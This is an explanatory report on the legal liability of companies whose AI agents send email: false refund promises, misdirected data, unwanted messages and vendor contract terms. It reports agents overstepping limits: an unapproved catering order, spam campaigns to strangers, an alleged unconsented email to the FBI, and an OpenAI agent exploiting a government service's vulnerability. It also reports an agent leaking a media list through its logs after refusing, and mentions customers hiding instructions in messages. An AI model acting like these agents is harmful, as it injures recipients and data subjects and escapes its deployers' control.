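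She could also claim for misrepresentation, because the email misstated a fact when it said her order qualified, but she might recover much less. Contract damages would give her the $89 she would have had if the company had kept its promise. Misrepresentation damages would put her where she would have been without the false statement. She would have kept the broken grinder and the $12 she spent on postage, so she would recover the $12 plus the grinder's scrap value.

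In *Moffatt*, Rivers stated the measure of damages for misrepresentation, but he used the bereavement fare as the value of each flight, so the award was close to what the chatbot's promise was worth. Another court might have calculated the award differently. A company can't assume that a customer who relies on a false statement will always recover the promised benefit, or that she will recover only her expenses.

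### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for somebody else, the principal, and can bind them. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, excludes computer programs because they can't agree to act for a principal, owe a principal loyalty, or hold rights and duties. It treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty instrument, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction.

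When a human employee makes an unauthorised promise, the doctrine of apparent authority binds the company if the customer reasonably believed that the employee had authority and her belief came from something the company did. For example, if a shop puts a clerk behind its returns desk and he promises a $400 refund, the shop owes it even if it had privately limited him to $100, because the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

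A retailer that lets software answer its support address has done much the same thing. A court can apply this reasoning by analogy without calling the software an agent, and the Restatement defines apparent authority to include the power of an "agent or other actor". An instruction in the system prompt never to offer more than $100 would then protect the retailer no better than the clerk's private instruction did.

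The two approaches could lead to different results for extreme promises. If the software is only an instrument, everything it sends is the company's own statement. Under apparent authority, the company is not bound by a promise that no customer could reasonably think a support desk had the power to make, such as $50,000 for a burned hand. In practice the difference is probably small, because what a reasonable recipient would have understood also matters in contract law.

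### Messages that nobody reviewed

American states had rules for contracts made by software long before companies used language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute.

Under Section 14, neither side can argue that there is no contract because no person looked at the messages. Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, one state's version, allows software acting for both parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did, and software can also form one with an individual. The section doesn't settle what the parties agreed, which the version in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* leaves to the ordinary law. An unreviewed email can therefore bind the retailer, but a court still has to find an offer and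 an acceptance in it.

Section 10 covers errors, and its main rule protects the person dealing with a company's agent. West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* lets an individual avoid the effect of her own error in dealing with the other party's software. Suppose a customer types 11 grinders instead of 1, and the agent confirms the order without giving her a chance to correct it. She can cancel if she tells the retailer promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The retailer has no matching right when its own agent makes a mistake.

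A company can use another part of section 10 only if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the second would have caught by following it. A retailer might agree on such a procedure with a large supplier, but is unlikely to do so with someone who bought one grinder. In all other cases, the Act leaves the matter to the company's contract and the general law of mistake.

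Section 14 and the customer's right to undo her own error apply only to an "automated transaction", which the Act defines as one in which no individual reviews the acts or records of at least one party in the ordinary course. The autonomous tier fits this definition, but the approval tier probably does not, because an employee reads the company's message and the customer reads and writes her own.

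Falling outside the definition doesn't reduce what the company owes, because a contract made with human review is an ordinary contract. But it may disadvantage the customer, who loses the special rule on typing errors. The Act sets no standard for review, so a court might have to decide whether someone who approves 476 drafts a day without opening a record has "reviewed" them.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country adopts it. Under the model law, an automated system's actions count as those of the party using it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It could also help a company whose system does something the company couldn't reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on that action if they knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

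### When the company doesn't have to pay

A company can escape an offer that was obviously a mistake. In a Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, an online shop listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and its software confirmed orders for 1,606 of them. The buyers lost because they knew the price was wrong. Under the rule from that case, as *Algorithmic Contracts* describes it, a contract is void at common law if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake.

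The retailer could use this defence if the agent offered $8,900 for an $89 grinder. It would struggle to use it against the customer with the 50-day-old order, because shops often refund $89 for a broken grinder. If the email had said that she was "within our 30-day refund period", the retailer could argue that she saw the mistake, because she knows roughly when she bought the grinder.

Working out who knew what is harder when the customer uses software too. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the platform, B2C2's trading program sold Ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. A majority of the court held Quoine liable for reversing them, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

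Both sides' programs had made the trades without human involvement, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the mistaken side must show that the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and that he acted to take advantage of this. His knowledge counts from the time he wrote the program until the contract formed. Asia Law Network reports that the court found B2C2's programmer had no actual knowledge of the mistake. The court also found that the mistake concerned how the platform worked, which wasn't enough for the defence. Quoine should have set its own limits on extreme prices.

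The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine reverse the trades because any human trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would suit an email agent better than the majority's test. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so a court could work back from the trade to the programmer's choices. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems for which this doesn't work. If a customer's shopping agent accepts a ridiculous refund at three in the morning, the retailer can prove very little under the majority's test, because the agent's developer never considered that offer and the customer was asleep. The retailer would have a reasonable defence if the court asked what an honest person would have noticed.

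The company may also avoid liability if the customer didn't reasonably rely on the email, for example because she knew the real policy or tricked the agent into making the promise by hiding instructions in her message. General warnings that AI can make mistakes are a weaker defence, because a company that invites customers to ask its agent about refunds can't easily argue that they were unreasonable to believe the answers.

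A company can also reduce what it owes by correcting the mistake before customers act on it. It can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, and a false statement that she hasn't acted on has cost her nothing. Suppose the retailer sends 6,000 customers a returns deadline that is two weeks too late, and 300 of them each post back an $89 item before the correction arrives. The retailer may owe up to $26,700, but most of the other 5,700 customers have no claim. A company that monitors its agent's emails and can write to everyone affected the same morning will therefore pay much less than one that waits for complaints.

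### Consumer law and the defence that the AI acted alone

Consumer law can apply even if no customer has lost anything. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares *Moffatt* with a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. A medical practice's chatbot had wrongly described the two doctors who ran the practice as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition. The court ordered the practice to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter.

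The practice made the argument that was missing from *Moffatt*, that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no person had decided on the answers, and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means of communication over which the practice had enough control. It reasoned that the practice could have stopped the false answers before launch, because it had done so after the complaint with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". It also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. It left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

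CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final, with an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed.

A better-known German ruling involves Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two of them connected a publishing house to subscription scams, apparently because the AI had confused it with other businesses. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible and banned most of the disputed claims. The summaries had their own wording and structure and included claims that weren't in any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the system that wrote them. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it.

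The ruling is a limited guide to false promises because the publisher was a third party that the summaries had wrongly accused, not a customer who had relied on them, and because it obtained an interim injunction, not damages. The court suggested that a duty to check a summary might begin only once somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide the point because the publisher had already complained to Google. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

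German courts also disagree with each other. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the Munich and Hamm rulings and earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg as converging on liability. He doesn't mention a Berlin decision of 1 June 2026 that went the other way. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries because users understand these as summaries of other people's websites.

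The Berlin reasoning would not help the retailer much, because its agent writes about the retailer's own orders and refund policy, and a customer has no reason to think the information comes from anyone else. The Hamm case is much closer to the retailer's situation, though it has received less attention than the Google case.

A California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records the bill, AB 316, as passed in October 2025. The statute gives the customer no new right to compensation, so she still has to prove the rest of her claim. A company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shares the fault (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The retailer could therefore say that its vendor's software was partly to blame, but whether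 it can recover money from the vendor depends largely on their contract.

### The same refund email in three tiers

Suppose the email about the 50-day-old order could have gone out under any of the three tiers. The order record has the same wrong date in each case, so an employee or reviewer would see what the agent saw. The customer would get the same email and mail back the grinder.

| Tier | Who acts for the company | Automated under the US Act? | Contract debt |
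|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend-only | The employee who sends the email | No | $89 |
| Approval | The reviewer who releases it | Probably not | $89 |
| Autonomous | The software, as the company's instrument | Yes | $89 |

The tier doesn't change what the company owes, because the customer can't see it. Whether there is a contract depends on how she could reasonably understand the email, given what it says and who sent it. An approval log showing that a person released the message might weaken the company's position, since the company could no longer argue that nobody meant to make the offer.

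The tier matters more for misrepresentation, where the customer has to show that the company was careless. Suppose the agent gets the warranty period wrong. In the approval tier, the company can point to its reviewer, but the customer's lawyer can ask how long she spent on the email and whether she opened the warranty. If she spent 23 seconds and didn't open it, the review is evidence of carelessness. In the autonomous tier, the company would have to rely on its trial results, templates and software limits, but careful testing could well be better evidence of care than a hurried approval.

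The tier also affects how many of these debts the company incurs. If the reviewer stops 60 of 100 false $89 promises a month, the most the company can owe for that month falls from $8,900 to $3,560. The company can also owe money for emails that reveal somebody's data or should never have been sent, but those raise different legal questions.

A company will often pay less than it legally owes. Moffatt waited 15 months from his first conversation with the chatbot to the decision, for C$650.88 in damages, and many customers would have given up. If only a quarter of customers insist on what they were promised, the retailer's break-even loss returns to about $667. Actions by regulators and consumer associations, as in the Hamm case, can restore some of the pressure lost when customers don't pursue their claims.

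For any single email, though, the retailer should usually just pay. If an employee costs $40 an hour, about two and a quarter hours of arguing costs as much as paying the $89.

### Whether companies should answer for agents as they do for staff

Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders think the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is responsible for inaccurate statements its human writers publish, and it is bound by contracts its human representatives sign in its name. If using AI excused the company, it would have a reason to replace people with software that makes more mistakes.

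The retailer's figures show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose employees make a false $89 promise in 1% of 10,000 emails a month, and an agent does so in 5%. If the company has to honour every promise, the employees' mistakes cost it $8,900 a month and the agent's cost it $44,500. If it can disown the agent's promises, customers bear the $44,500 instead. The company would then save $8,900 a month on false promises by using the agent, even though the agent makes five times as many.

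One objection is that a deployer can't foresee what its agent will write. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines whether developers and deployers should be liable for outcomes they can't fully anticipate. A small retailer that buys an agent product can't inspect the model or predict a particular sentence, just as an employer can't predict every sentence its staff write. But the retailer does decide whether the agent can write freely about refunds or only fill in a template, and the court in Hamm relied on this sort of control.

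Grünecker, a law firm, warns that search engine providers may restrict their systems too much if they are liable for every generated statement. The retailer might likewise have its agent refuse all questions about warranties, and customers who would have got a correct answer in seconds would wait until morning. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make some uses of AI unprofitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome". That is easier to accept for refund emails, which a template or a person could handle instead, than for a free service that summarises millions of websites.

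A more serious weakness of the comparison with staff is that it doesn't set a standard of care for the agent. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's false statement if the employee was careless, and courts know roughly what a competent clerk would have done, but there is no equivalent standard for a language model. A court could ask whether the company was careful in choosing, testing and limiting the agent, but a customer misled by a well-tested agent might then get nothing. Or it could make the company pay for every false statement, which would be stricter than the rule for an honest mistake by a careful employee.

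This weakness hardly matters for promises, because a company has to keep its contracts however careful it was. The retailer owes the $89 whether a clerk or an agent made the offer. The weakness does matter for the agent's statements of fact, such as a wrong answer about what the warranty covers. It is probably better to make the company pay for those errors without proof of carelessness, at least when the statement is about its own products and policies. The company can prevent them at the lowest cost, and a customer can't realistically prove how well the company tested the agent.

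## Emails that disclose data or should never have been sent

If the retailer's agent wrongly promises a customer $89, the company can fix the mistake by paying her. If the agent sends her order history to a stranger, money helps much less, because the stranger has already read it. An email to someone who never wanted to hear from the company is no easier to fix, because an apology would be another unwanted email.

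### The media list in the logs

In March 2026, a reporter at the news site Semafor received a pitch from an agent called Gaskell, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw and an Anthropic model. Seven agents, overseen by three people, were organising a technology networking event. The reporter asked which other journalists Gaskell had contacted. Gaskell refused to say, answering that "media lists are not something we share externally". The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell sent them. The logs contained the names of the other reporters and some of its correspondence with them. They also showed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

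Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation. One exchange with an experimental project can't show how often agents make this mistake, but it shows how a refusal can fail. Gaskell withheld the list when the reporter asked for it by name, but released the same information in response to a differently worded request. The retailer's agent might likewise refuse to send a stranger Mrs Smith's orders, then paste them into a reply when he asks to see the records behind its last answer. An agent that can't read the logs or look up anyone else's orders can't disclose them, however the request is worded.

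### Who is answerable for a disclosure

The UK and the EU have closely related versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can also apply to a foreign retailer that sells to people there. Under the UK version, unauthorised disclosure of personal data is a breach even if it was an accident, whether a clerk or an agent caused it. Financial Reporter gives an email to the wrong recipient as an example.

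Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For customers' order records, that is the retailer. A vendor that handles the records only on the retailer's instructions is a processor. If a bug in the vendor's product swaps two recipients, the vendor must tell the retailer without undue delay, but the retailer has to deal with the regulator and the customers. If the vendor also uses the emails for its own purposes, such as training a model, it is a controller for that use.

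The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It also lists the division of controller and processor roles along the supply chain as a new risk, so a deployer should settle those roles with its vendor before anything goes wrong. Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not guidance or a formal regulatory position.

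In its report, the ICO warns against designing agents that connect to databases they don't need, or that nobody can monitor or stop. For example, an agent that only answers questions about delivery dates doesn't need access to customers' purchase histories.

### When the company has to tell anyone

A controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. If the risk is likely to be high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must record every breach internally, even those it doesn't report.

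The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, analyzed example data breaches in *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022). Several resemble breaches an email agent might cause.

| What happened | Tell the regulator? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop swapped two shoe orders, along with packing bills giving names and addresses | No | Not required, but the shop needs their help to fix the mistake |
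| The organiser of a course sent 15 participants' names, email addresses and food preferences to former participants | No | No |
| An insurer posted one policyholder's birth date, car registration and premium to another | Yes | No |
| A public office emailed jobseekers a file with the social security numbers of more than 60,000 of them | Yes | Yes |
| A caller posing as a customer got a telecom company to send billing information to a new email address | Yes | Yes |

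If the retailer's agent sends one customer's grinder receipt to another, the case resembles the swapped shoes, and an internal record is probably enough. The request from a new address for past orders is much closer to the telecom case, which the EDPB rated high-risk because billing data can reveal a person's habits and contacts and could help a stalker. The EDPB suggested sending a confirmation request to the customer's former contact details, which the retailer's software could do before releasing any order history.

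The 72 hours include nights and weekends, and they start when the company becomes aware of the breach. That moment can be hard to identify if an agent answers the complaints inbox. Suppose a stranger writes on Saturday morning that he has received somebody else's order history, and the agent replies with thanks for his feedback. It is unclear whether the company is "aware" at that point or only when an employee reads the message on Monday. To avoid a dispute with the regulator over this, the retailer's software should send any message that mentions a wrong recipient straight to a person, including at weekends.

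The EU may relax these rules. Member states agreed on a position on 21 October 2026 that would give companies 96 hours to notify, and only for breaches likely to result in a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The insurer in the table would no longer have to report its mistake. But The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. The 72-hour rule applies until the law changes, and a change in EU law wouldn't alter the UK's version.

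In the United States, state breach notification laws usually cover only particular kinds of data, such as Social Security and bank account numbers, so a company that emails a customer's order history to the wrong person often doesn't have to notify anyone.

### How often people make the same mistake

People often send data to the wrong address. Organisations reported 1,744 such emails to the ICO in 2023, according to Beyond Encryption, a company that sells secure email. They were the most common type of incident, making up 16% of all reports. *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, also lists misdirected email as the most common type among the 61 breaches reported there that quarter. Counting breaches of every kind, not just those involving email, about 75% of those reported to the ICO in early 2025 did not involve a cyberattack,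 according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

These figures are only a loose baseline because they count reports. Nobody knows how many emails the reporting organisations sent, or how many misdirected ones they never noticed or didn't have to report. The figures do show that employees who type addresses by hand sometimes get them wrong.

The retailer could count its employees' misdirected emails during the draft-only trial, but a fair comparison with the agent would take a long time. If employees misdirect one email in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 correctly addressed drafts, or three months of the retailer's mail, to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. It is quicker to have code compare every address with the order record, whether an employee or the agent wrote the email.

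### Emails that nobody wanted

An email can be accurate, polite and correctly addressed, and still be one the company should not have sent. In December 2025, the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals, told their agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. Acts were to count only if the recipients confirmed that they appreciated them. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log whose AI-written summary may contain errors, records 157 completed acts by Christmas Day and a single confirmed positive reply, from a chair-caning business. The agents had carefully checked that each email was sent, which is much easier than checking whether the recipient appreciated it.

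One message went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, wrote six paragraphs of praise and sent them through Gmail. Pike was furious. Dan Abramov, another developer, wrote to the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop."

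The organisers then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, said that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. Willison thought that disabling the agents' email accounts would have been a better fix, until he realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere, so it needed the instruction too. The retailer doesn't have this problem if its agent has a refund tool and a delivery tool instead of a web browser.

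Willison argues that a person should always decide whether to contact a stranger. This is less work for a business than it seems, because a person can approve a whole campaign at once, as with the returns notice to 6,000 customers. The approver reads one text, asks where the addresses came from and decides whether the recipients have any reason to want the message.

In September 2026, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) presents this only as an allegation, and one user's claim is very weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. But an agent with permission to send from someone's mailbox could send such an email, so the user would need the log of its tool calls to prove what happened.

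### Marketing law and defamation

The law on unwanted email mostly concerns marketing. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company send commercial email without asking first. Each message must have honest sender details, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The company must honour opt-outs within 10 business days. Regulators can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per email, but ordinary recipients can't sue under the Act.

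The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which are based on an EU directive, require a company to get an individual's consent before sending them marketing by email. The main exception covers existing customers, if the company advertises similar products and gave them a chance to refuse when it collected their details and in every message since. The consent rule doesn't apply to corporate addresses.

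The special offer to the grinder customer who had refused marketing would break both sets of rules. An agent could also break them less obviously by adding "20% off our new model" to her refund confirmation, because the promotion may turn a service message into marketing. A fixed template prevents this, and code can check the opt-out list. Pike's thank-you note was unwelcome, but CAN-SPAM probably didn't cover it because it advertised no product.

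An agent can also defame someone, which roughly means sending a third party a false statement that damages that person's reputation. Suppose a payment company asks about a disputed charge, and the agent confuses the customer with someone of the same surname and replies that she has a history of refund fraud. English law requires serious harm to her reputation, and American courts generally require that the sender was at least careless. A company often has a defence if it honestly warned somebody with a legitimate interest in knowing, but it is less clear whose honesty a court would examine when software wrote the warning. The retailer should keep accusations in the recommend-only tier.

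### Costs that no claim recovers

Suppose the retailer's agent sends an irrelevant offer to 6,000 people, and each spends 30 seconds opening and deleting it. Together they lose 50 hours, worth $2,000 at the reviewer's cost of $40 an hour. One hour of review could have prevented the email, but the retailer pays none of the $2,000 because nobody will sue over 30 seconds.

If 60 of those people stop buying from the retailer, and each would have brought in $20 of profit a year, the retailer loses $1,200 a year, even if nobody complains. Estimating the cost of a wrong send from refunds and legal claims misses this loss. Other companies can lose goodwill too. Because AI Village's emails carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", some people blamed Anthropic, although Willison notes that it had nothing to do with running the experiment.

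Agents make such emails easy to write, so the burden on recipients could grow. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in messages that appear to come from someone asking an AI to find 500 people and write each of them a customised pitch. He finds these worse than ordinary mass mail because they fake a personal connection. Recipients also have to read further before they can tell that the email is an advertisement.

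### What recall and undo-send can do

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds so that a person at the screen can cancel it, but it can't recall the message once it is sent. An agent that sends through Gmail's programming interface doesn't get this delay unless the developer builds one. The European Data Protection Board recommends such a delay as a precaution against misdirected messages.

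Outlook can recall an email after it has been sent, but only from mailboxes within the same organisation. A recall may remove a complaint forwarded to the wrong warehouse team, but it can't remove an order history from a customer's Gmail account. Even when a recall succeeds, someone may already have read the message.

The retailer can get closer to a real recall by keeping sensitive content out of the email. The agent instead sends a link to a page on the company's website, where the customer has to sign in to see her past orders. If the email goes to the wrong person, he can't open the page, and the company can disable the link. The company's server also records whether anyone opened the link, which helps in judging the risk. Signing in is slightly more work for customers, so this method suits order histories better than delivery dates.

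### What to do after a wrong send

Suppose that at 9:10 on a Monday, a retailer's employee reads a message from a customer who has received someone else's order history. The retailer should take these steps, some of them at the same time.

1. Stop the queue, including delayed and scheduled messages. Until somebody knows the cause, this means all of the agent's email.
2. Count the people affected by searching for every message with the same cause, such as a template or a faulty way of matching names. Here the search finds 40 emails since Friday evening.
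3. Preserve the logs before anyone repairs the fault. The retailer needs the messages, the tool calls, the instructions, the documents the agent read and the version of the model, and should ask the vendor to keep its own records.
4. Recall what it can, disable any links and correct the rest.
5. Notify the regulator by 9:10 on Thursday if the breach meets the threshold, tell the people at high risk immediately, and tell the insurer.
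6. Compensate people for what the mistake cost them.
7. Demote that class of email to approval until the agent passes a new trial.

The correction should be short. For misdirected email, the EDPB recommends apologising, telling the recipients to delete the message and advising them that they have no right to use the addresses in it. The company should put recipients in the blind-copy field so that the apology doesn't disclose their addresses to one another. It can't force them to delete the original message, as the EDPB acknowledges in the case of the 60,000 jobseekers. If the wrong email contained a promise, a prompt correction may also reach customers before they rely on the promise.

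An employee should look at each of the 40 disclosures, because one customer may be in danger even if the average risk is low. If a woman's new address has gone to a former partner she is hiding from, the retailer should phone her before it finishes counting the other disclosures.

Companies are often late with these notices. Beyond Encryption reports that 42% of incidents in 2023 reached the ICO after more than 72 hours, and it puts the maximum penalty for delay at £8.7 million or 2% of global turnover. A controller that doesn't yet know everything can send what it has and add the rest later.

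OpenAI's 2026 notice to the Australian government shows the danger of delaying disclosure, although the incident was unauthorised access rather than a wrong email. In June, one of the company's agents was looking for public statistics on medicine spending when it exploited a vulnerability in a government health statistics service and reached internal files, though no individual patient records. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told Australia on 10 September, but elsewhere puts the discovery in July. Even if the August date is right, the agency spent more than three weeks unaware of a vulnerability that OpenAI knew about.

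The notice was a brief email that recommended investigating the vulnerability, offered a briefing and ended with "Best". Its tone became a news story. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and the Australian government is investigating whether anyone broke the law. The retailer can avoid the same mistake by having a manager write its notice, since few emails are less suitable for an agent to write. The notice should state plainly what the agent did, whose data it exposed, what the company has stopped and whom to phone.

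Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but they must prove the harm. This includes harm from accidental breaches, and a lawyer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Employee Data Breaches Surge to Seven-Year High* warns employers about mistakes that cause staff stress or anxiety. The most useful payment may be for something practical, such as new locks for the woman whose address the agent disclosed.

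Demoting an agent is the easiest step to postpone, especially if the first incident does little visible harm. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, AI Village's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, and most went to addresses the agents had made up, so few real people complained. Binksmith said afterwards that the team should probably have told the agents to stop then, but the agents were still free to email strangers until they wrote to Rob Pike on Christmas Day.

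## Recovering the loss from the vendor or an insurer

Suppose the retailer's vendor releases a faulty update that swaps recipients in outgoing mail. The swap happens after the retailer's own address checks, so they don't catch it, and over one weekend 600 customers' order histories go to strangers. The retailer pays those customers $90,000 in compensation and spends another $90,000 on lawyers, an investigation and notices.

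The retailer has about as strong a case against its vendor as a deployer could have, because it could neither see the fault nor fix it. But their contract has a liability cap, which limits what the vendor must pay to one year's fees, or $24,000. Even if the vendor admits full liability and pays that amount, the retailer must cover the remaining $156,000 from insurance or its own funds.

### What standard terms promise

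A company that builds its own agent on a Claude model accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. If it buys a finished agent instead, it signs the vendor's contract, which often has similar terms, and the vendor deals with the model developer. Anthropic's terms cover "outputs", meaning the responses the model generates, which presumably include a request to send an email. They have no separate rule for an agent's actions.

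| Question | Anthropic's terms | Effect on a wrong send |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a person checks the output? | The customer | The choice of tier is the deployer's responsibility |
| Does Anthropic promise accuracy? | No, it supplies the service "as is" | A false warranty answer is not in itself a breach |
| Which outside claims does Anthropic cover? | Intellectual property claims | It doesn't cover claims over false promises or disclosures |
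| Which losses do the terms exclude? | Indirect losses, including lost profits and goodwill | The deployer bears the cost of customers who leave |
| What is the most either side pays? | The previous 12 months' fees | A small customer can recover only a small amount |

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, usually including their legal costs. Anthropic's indemnity would help if a competitor claimed that the agent's email copied its text, but not if one of the deployer's customers claimed a refund the agent had promised. The deployer must also indemnify and defend Anthropic against outside claims related to the data it supplies or to its breaches of the usage policy. The cap doesn't apply to either indemnity. If a deployer let its agent send legal advice without the human review that Anthropic requires, and the recipient sued Anthropic, the deployer could therefore owe far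 more than a year's fees.

The cap can also be much lower than a year's fees. For services still in beta, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and Anthropic gives no indemnity for those services. Before promoting a class of email, a deployer should check whether the agent depends on a beta feature.

Collecting the money may be expensive. A customer with a dispute has to try to settle it informally for 45 days. If that fails, a customer outside Europe has to go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. At an assumed $500 an hour, 48 hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as the retailer's $24,000 cap.

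Other large providers offer similar terms. According to the trade publication Reworked, none guarantees accuracy, all exclude liability for consequential losses, and they typically cap damages at 12 months' fees. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use the output of its Copilot assistant. OpenAI's business agreement also states that OpenAI and the customer are not each other's legal agents, according to an April 2026 review of AI companies' terms by the Loyal Agents project. This makes it harder for a deployer to argue that OpenAI owes it the loyalty and care that a human agent would owe.

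Salesforce has traditionally gone slightly further in its main subscription agreement, promising that the service will perform materially as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, and Salesforce can't fix it, the customer can cancel and get back the fees for the unused period, but that refund would do little to cover a retailer's $180,000 loss.

### The "solely responsible" clause

In November 2026, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* warned that one of the biggest builders of AI agents was making business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm didn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Meta, because National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the same phrase from Meta's updated Commercial Terms. Those terms would also have customers assume "any and all risks" of the AI features and the resulting content.

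Meta planned to bring the terms into force on 30 October, then moved the date to 20 November. It paused them ten days before the new date (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). The clause therefore shows terms that Meta wanted but its customers had not agreed to.

Advertisers made most of the complaints about it. Agencies said Meta's advertising tools had added translations and AI images to ads without anyone opting in (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). An advertiser could then be responsible for content it hadn't written, requested or seen. An email deployer would be in the same position if its vendor's software rewrote a message after the reviewer approved it.

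Anthropic's terms don't use the phrase "solely responsible," but they have much the same effect. A customer that can prove a breach can still recover up to a year's fees, whereas a vendor could argue that a "solely responsible" clause leaves nothing to recover.

Meta's indemnity clause is a greater danger to a business that uses Meta's agents to answer customers. According to National Law Review, Meta's Business AI Terms require businesses to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of these agents. If an agent on WhatsApp misstated a refund policy, the business might have to pay both the customer and Meta's lawyers.

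### Why vendors refuse to promise more

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that vendors usually exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause, including lost profits, fines and damage to reputation.

A vendor has an understandable reason to exclude lost profits, because they depend on the size of the customer's business rather than the fee the customer pays. If two companies each pay $24,000 a year and lose 1% of their annual profit after the same faulty email, the one that normally makes a $1 million profit loses $10,000, while the one that makes $1 billion loses $10 million. Damage to reputation is even harder to price, because nobody can say exactly how many customers left over one email. The size of a fine may depend on what the deployer did afterwards, such as whether it reported a data breach on time, and some countries don't let a company pass a fine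 to someone else.

Contracts often exclude these losses as "indirect" or "consequential", but those terms are open to dispute. Anthropic's clause excludes indirect losses "including lost profits". Lost profit can be a direct result of a wrong send, so a customer's lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only profits lost indirectly. The vendor's lawyer could argue that the $90,000 the retailer paid its customers was an indirect loss. The retailer can therefore expect at most the $24,000, and may get less.

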